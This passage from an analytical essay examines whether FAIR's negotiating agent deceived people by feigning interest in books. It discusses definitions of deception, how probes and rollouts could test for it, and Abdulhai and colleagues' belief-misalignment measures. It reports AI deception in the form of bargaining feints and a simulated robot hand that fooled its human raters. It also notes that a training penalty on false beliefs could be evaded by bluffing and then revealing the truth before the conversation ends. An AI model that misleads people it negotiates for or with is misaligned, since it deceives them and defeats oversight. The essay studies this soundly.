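Nobody asked the person what they thought the agent wanted, so there is no record of a false belief. The person might have accepted the final deal whether or not they believed the agent wanted the books.

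A false belief could have made the deal look fairer than it was. Under either list remaining in the last row of the table above, the agent would have scored much lower than it did.

| What the person might believe the agent's items are worth | Agent's apparent score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each book 1, each hat 3, the ball 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Each book 2, each hat 1, the ball 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Each hat 5, nothing else (the truth) | 10 | 6 |

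On the first of these lists, the deal is an even split. FAIR's other results show that people often rejected poor deals from stubborn partners even though this lost them points, so the appearance of fairness may well have mattered. A person who knew the truth could also have insisted on one of the hats, since the agent would still have gained by agreeing.

So the false belief could plausibly have earned the agent points. That meets the 2025 survey's definition, which counts a possible benefit, provided that the person did form the belief. Showing an actual benefit would take an experiment. Comparing the agent's scores with and without the opening request for the books would show whether the request worked, but not why. It might work just by setting a high starting point, as any large demand does. The researchers would also have to ask each person, before the deal closed, what they thought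 each item was worth to the agent. If the gain came only from people who wrongly thought the agent wanted the books, that would be good evidence of deception.

### What the agent represented

Lewis and colleagues write that deceit requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs". Their design has no component for this, though the network might have learned to do something like it within its running summary of the conversation.

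Researchers could test whether the network encodes what the partner wants by using a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. They could train it on the partner's values, which the dataset includes. But a bluff depends on what the partner thinks the agent wants, and the dataset doesn't record that because FAIR never asked its players. By the standard in their own paper, then, Lewis and colleagues didn't show that their agents could deceive.

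The causal definition of intention avoids this problem because it depends only on the agent's choices, which are easy to examine using rollouts. Suppose asking for the books gets a higher average score in the simulations than asking for the hats alone. A researcher could rig the simulations so that the agent always ends up with both hats, whatever it says first. If the advantage disappeared, then by this definition the agent intended to win the hats by asking for the books.

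That would still not be an intention to mislead. To test for one, a researcher could start with a conversation in which the partner already thinks the agent wants the books. If asking for them still raised the agent's score, the request would have to be helping in some way other than creating that belief. If asking for the books gave the agent no advantage to begin with, the agent was probably just indifferent to them. The test can't be exact, because the simulated partner only responds to the conversation and has no separate belief that a researcher can set.

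### Whether training rewarded misleading people

Functional definitions don't require the agent to represent anything, but they do require that the behavior was reinforced because it misled someone. In an example from Park and colleagues' survey, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when people watching through a camera approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. It had no representation of the people watching, but they approved only because they were misled, so training reinforced misleading them.

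FAIR's reinforcement learning had no such direct link, and the frozen partner gave in so easily that the agent seldom needed a feint. The feint's function was to mislead only if the frozen partner gave up the hats more readily after a request for the books, and training strengthened the request for that reason. A researcher could easily check the first condition by trying openings with and without that request thousands of times, because the frozen partner never changes.

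Even with a positive result, it would be unclear whom the agent had misled, because its frozen partner was a network that imitated people and may not have had beliefs in any ordinary sense. A defender of the functional view can reply that the partner behaved like a person who had formed the false belief. Biologists reason in roughly the same way about a predator that takes a harmless butterfly for a poisonous one. The reply seems reasonable, but it still needs evidence that the partner's behaviour changed.

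Rollouts raise a different issue, because the program picks the message during the game and doesn't learn from the result. If it picked the request for books because the simulated partner then conceded more, one could say it selected the message for its misleading effect. Nobody has published the scores that would show whether that was the reason.

### A tactic that people use

The best argument for calling the behaviour deceptive is that it closely resembles something people do on purpose. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied negotiations with a "common-value issue", on which both sides want the same outcome without realising it. A negotiator can pretend to want the opposite, then give way in return for something else. In their laboratory simulation, participants misrepresented their interests this way in 28% of negotiations.

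The books in FAIR's conversation were nearly a common-value issue, because the person wanted them and the agent had no reason to keep them. But the agent was indifferent to who got the books, whereas a negotiator in O'Connor and Carnevale's situation wants the same outcome as the other side.

O'Connor and Carnevale found that the strategy led to favourable outcomes and took two forms. Some people actively misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet about their preferences when the other side happened to make an offer they liked. FAIR's agent is closer to the first group because it asked for the books.

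Their study also found that a negotiator's aspirations predicted these good outcomes better than accurate perception of the situation did. This suggests that an agent can benefit from the tactic without a good picture of its partner, so the lack of a partner model is a weaker objection than it seems. But it also suggests that much of the benefit may come from aiming high, and FAIR's reward-trained agents made large demands whether or not the items had any value to them.

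Park and colleagues' test is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human. Most observers would probably call it deceptive if a person asked for books they had no use for and then traded them away. But those observers would be assuming a motive, because people rarely ask for things they don't want without a reason. FAIR's agent, whose score didn't depend on the books, might well ask for them without one.

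### Bids and bluffs

One objection is that an opening demand is a bid, which no sensible negotiator treats as a report of what the other side wants. FAIR collected its human dialogues through an interface that included the instruction to "try hard to get as many points as you can", so players had reason to expect some posturing.

The philosopher Thomas Carson makes a version of this argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He holds that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker "warrants" it, meaning that they promise or guarantee, at least implicitly, that it is true. Two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions, and who both know this, give no such guarantee. When one of them falsely says "that is the highest I can go", it isn't a lie by Carson's definition. The philosopher Roy Sorensen disagrees and thinks that a negotiator can tell a bald-faced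 lie, one that doesn't aim to deceive.

This argument works better against the charge of lying than against the charge of deception. Carson's definition of deception doesn't require the speaker to guarantee that a statement is true. A bid fails to deceive only if the other side sees through it, and nobody knows whether FAIR's participants did. Poker players expect bluffs and the rules allow them, but a bluff still works by making opponents believe that a hand is better than it is. The convention affects whether bluffing is wrong much more than whether it is deceptive. Park and colleagues count the bluffs of Pluribus, a poker program, as deception, which seems a fair use of the word.

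### Can a predictor of words intend anything?

Another objection is that FAIR's agent can't intend to mislead anyone because it only generates words from learned probabilities. Critics have made the same point about large language models. In 2021, Bender and colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that predict the next word without understanding it. Park and colleagues reply that even if the criticism is right, researchers would still have to distinguish between outputs that give people true beliefs and outputs that give them false ones.

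They also describe functionalism, the philosophical view that having a belief or desire depends on how a state functions, not on what the system is made of. Some functionalists would attribute a goal to any system if doing so explains its behaviour well. Others also want evidence of internal representations.

The objection applies best to the imitation model, which was trained only to write what people would write. The RL+rollouts agent chooses messages by the points it expects, so it's reasonable to say that it pursues points. We should say that it also wants the person to think it values the books only if this predicts something that the pursuit of points alone doesn't. For instance, the agent should ask for items that are worthless to it more often when its partner seems to want them, and less often when the partner already knows that the agent doesn't value them.

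### Measuring what listeners believe

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose 2025 study also counted deceptive messages in this game, tried to measure the listener's beliefs directly, using language models in place of people. One model played a speaker who might deceive, another played a listener who was not told to be suspicious, and a third judged the conversation. The study used 3,372 dialogues from FAIR's game and several thousand from each of three other tasks, in which a seller, a nutritionist or a charity worker tries to persuade someone.

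They compared several measures, three of which matter most here. The "deception count" is the share of the speaker's messages that the judge considers deceptive. "Deceptive regret" is how far the listener's beliefs move after each message, in any direction. "Belief misalignment" is their own measure of belief error, and it compares how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth before the conversation and after it:

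belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

| Task | Deception count | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.364 | 0.301 | 0.419 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.124 | 0.391 | 0.412 |
| Charity appeal | 0.170 | 0.327 | 0.512 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.395 | 0.392 | 0.362 |

Of the four tasks, FAIR's game has the most deception by the count and the least by belief misalignment. Abdulhai and colleagues list the game in one passage among the tasks where deception is more common, but write in another that it produces the least, because most models play it badly and give literal answers.

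The two measures roughly follow the two kinds of definition. For the deception count, the researchers asked the judge, a language model, whether each message "intends to deceive", so the count depends on the model's judgment of intention. Belief misalignment measures only the effect on the listener. It agreed best with human opinion. Its correlation with the ratings of 20 annotators was 0.788 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.672 for the deception count. Those ratings covered 60 dialogues, only 15 of them from this game.

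The belief scores are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.362 doesn't mean that 36% of the listener's beliefs were false. Before rescaling, a negative score meant the conversation had brought the listener closer to the truth. Most raw scores in the house-showing task lay between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as well informed as before would score about 0.67, and the task's average of 0.419 would mean that buyers ended up better informed on average. The paper gives no such range for FAIR's game, so its low score may not mean it has less deception than the other tasks.

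Abdulhai and colleagues also varied the speaker's instructions. Their results show a strange pattern when averaged across the seven models they tested under every instruction.

| Instruction to the speaker in FAIR's game | Average belief misalignment |
|---|---|
| None beyond the rules of the game | 0.31 |
| Lie and deceive to get more points | 0.43 |
| Be honest about preferences while seeking points | 0.43 |
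| Maximise points at all costs | 0.43 |

Telling the models to be honest raised the score exactly as much as telling them to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that requests for honesty often backfired and suggested that the models might overcorrect. It's also possible that the measure responds to something other than dishonesty in this game. They write that telling models to maximise points "markedly reduces" belief misalignment here, but in their own figures it rose for seven of the eight models.

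A more basic problem with using belief misalignment to detect feigned interest is that it compares only the listener's beliefs at the beginning and end of a conversation, while a feint misleads the listener partway through. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker values the books, which are in fact worthless to the speaker. The speaker asks for them, and the listener's estimate rises to 80%. Then the speaker gives them up, and it falls to 30%. With two messages, belief misalignment is (0.3 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or −0.1, as if the speaker had been informative. Deceptive regret, which adds up the movements in between, is (0.3 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.4. FAIR's game has the lowest misalignment of the four tasks and, by a slight margin, the highest regret. Frequent feints would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary haggling, in which players change their demands and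 gradually learn what the other side wants.

The results also provide little evidence about how people would behave. The listeners had no reason to be suspicious, and 99.8% of the games ended in agreement, compared with 57.2% when FAIR's RL+rollouts agent negotiated with people. The eight models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are more than two years old.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning and got their headline result, a 77.6% reduction in deception. A small Llama model trained this way on the house-showing task had a deception score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The result may not carry over to bargaining. A seller who gives a buyer a false idea of a house usually needs the buyer to keep believing it, so a penalty on false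 beliefs at the end of the conversation discourages the lie. A negotiator who feigns interest in the books needs the other side to believe it only until they agree to the trade. An agent trained with this penalty on FAIR's game could keep bluffing, as long as it revealed the truth before the conversation ended.
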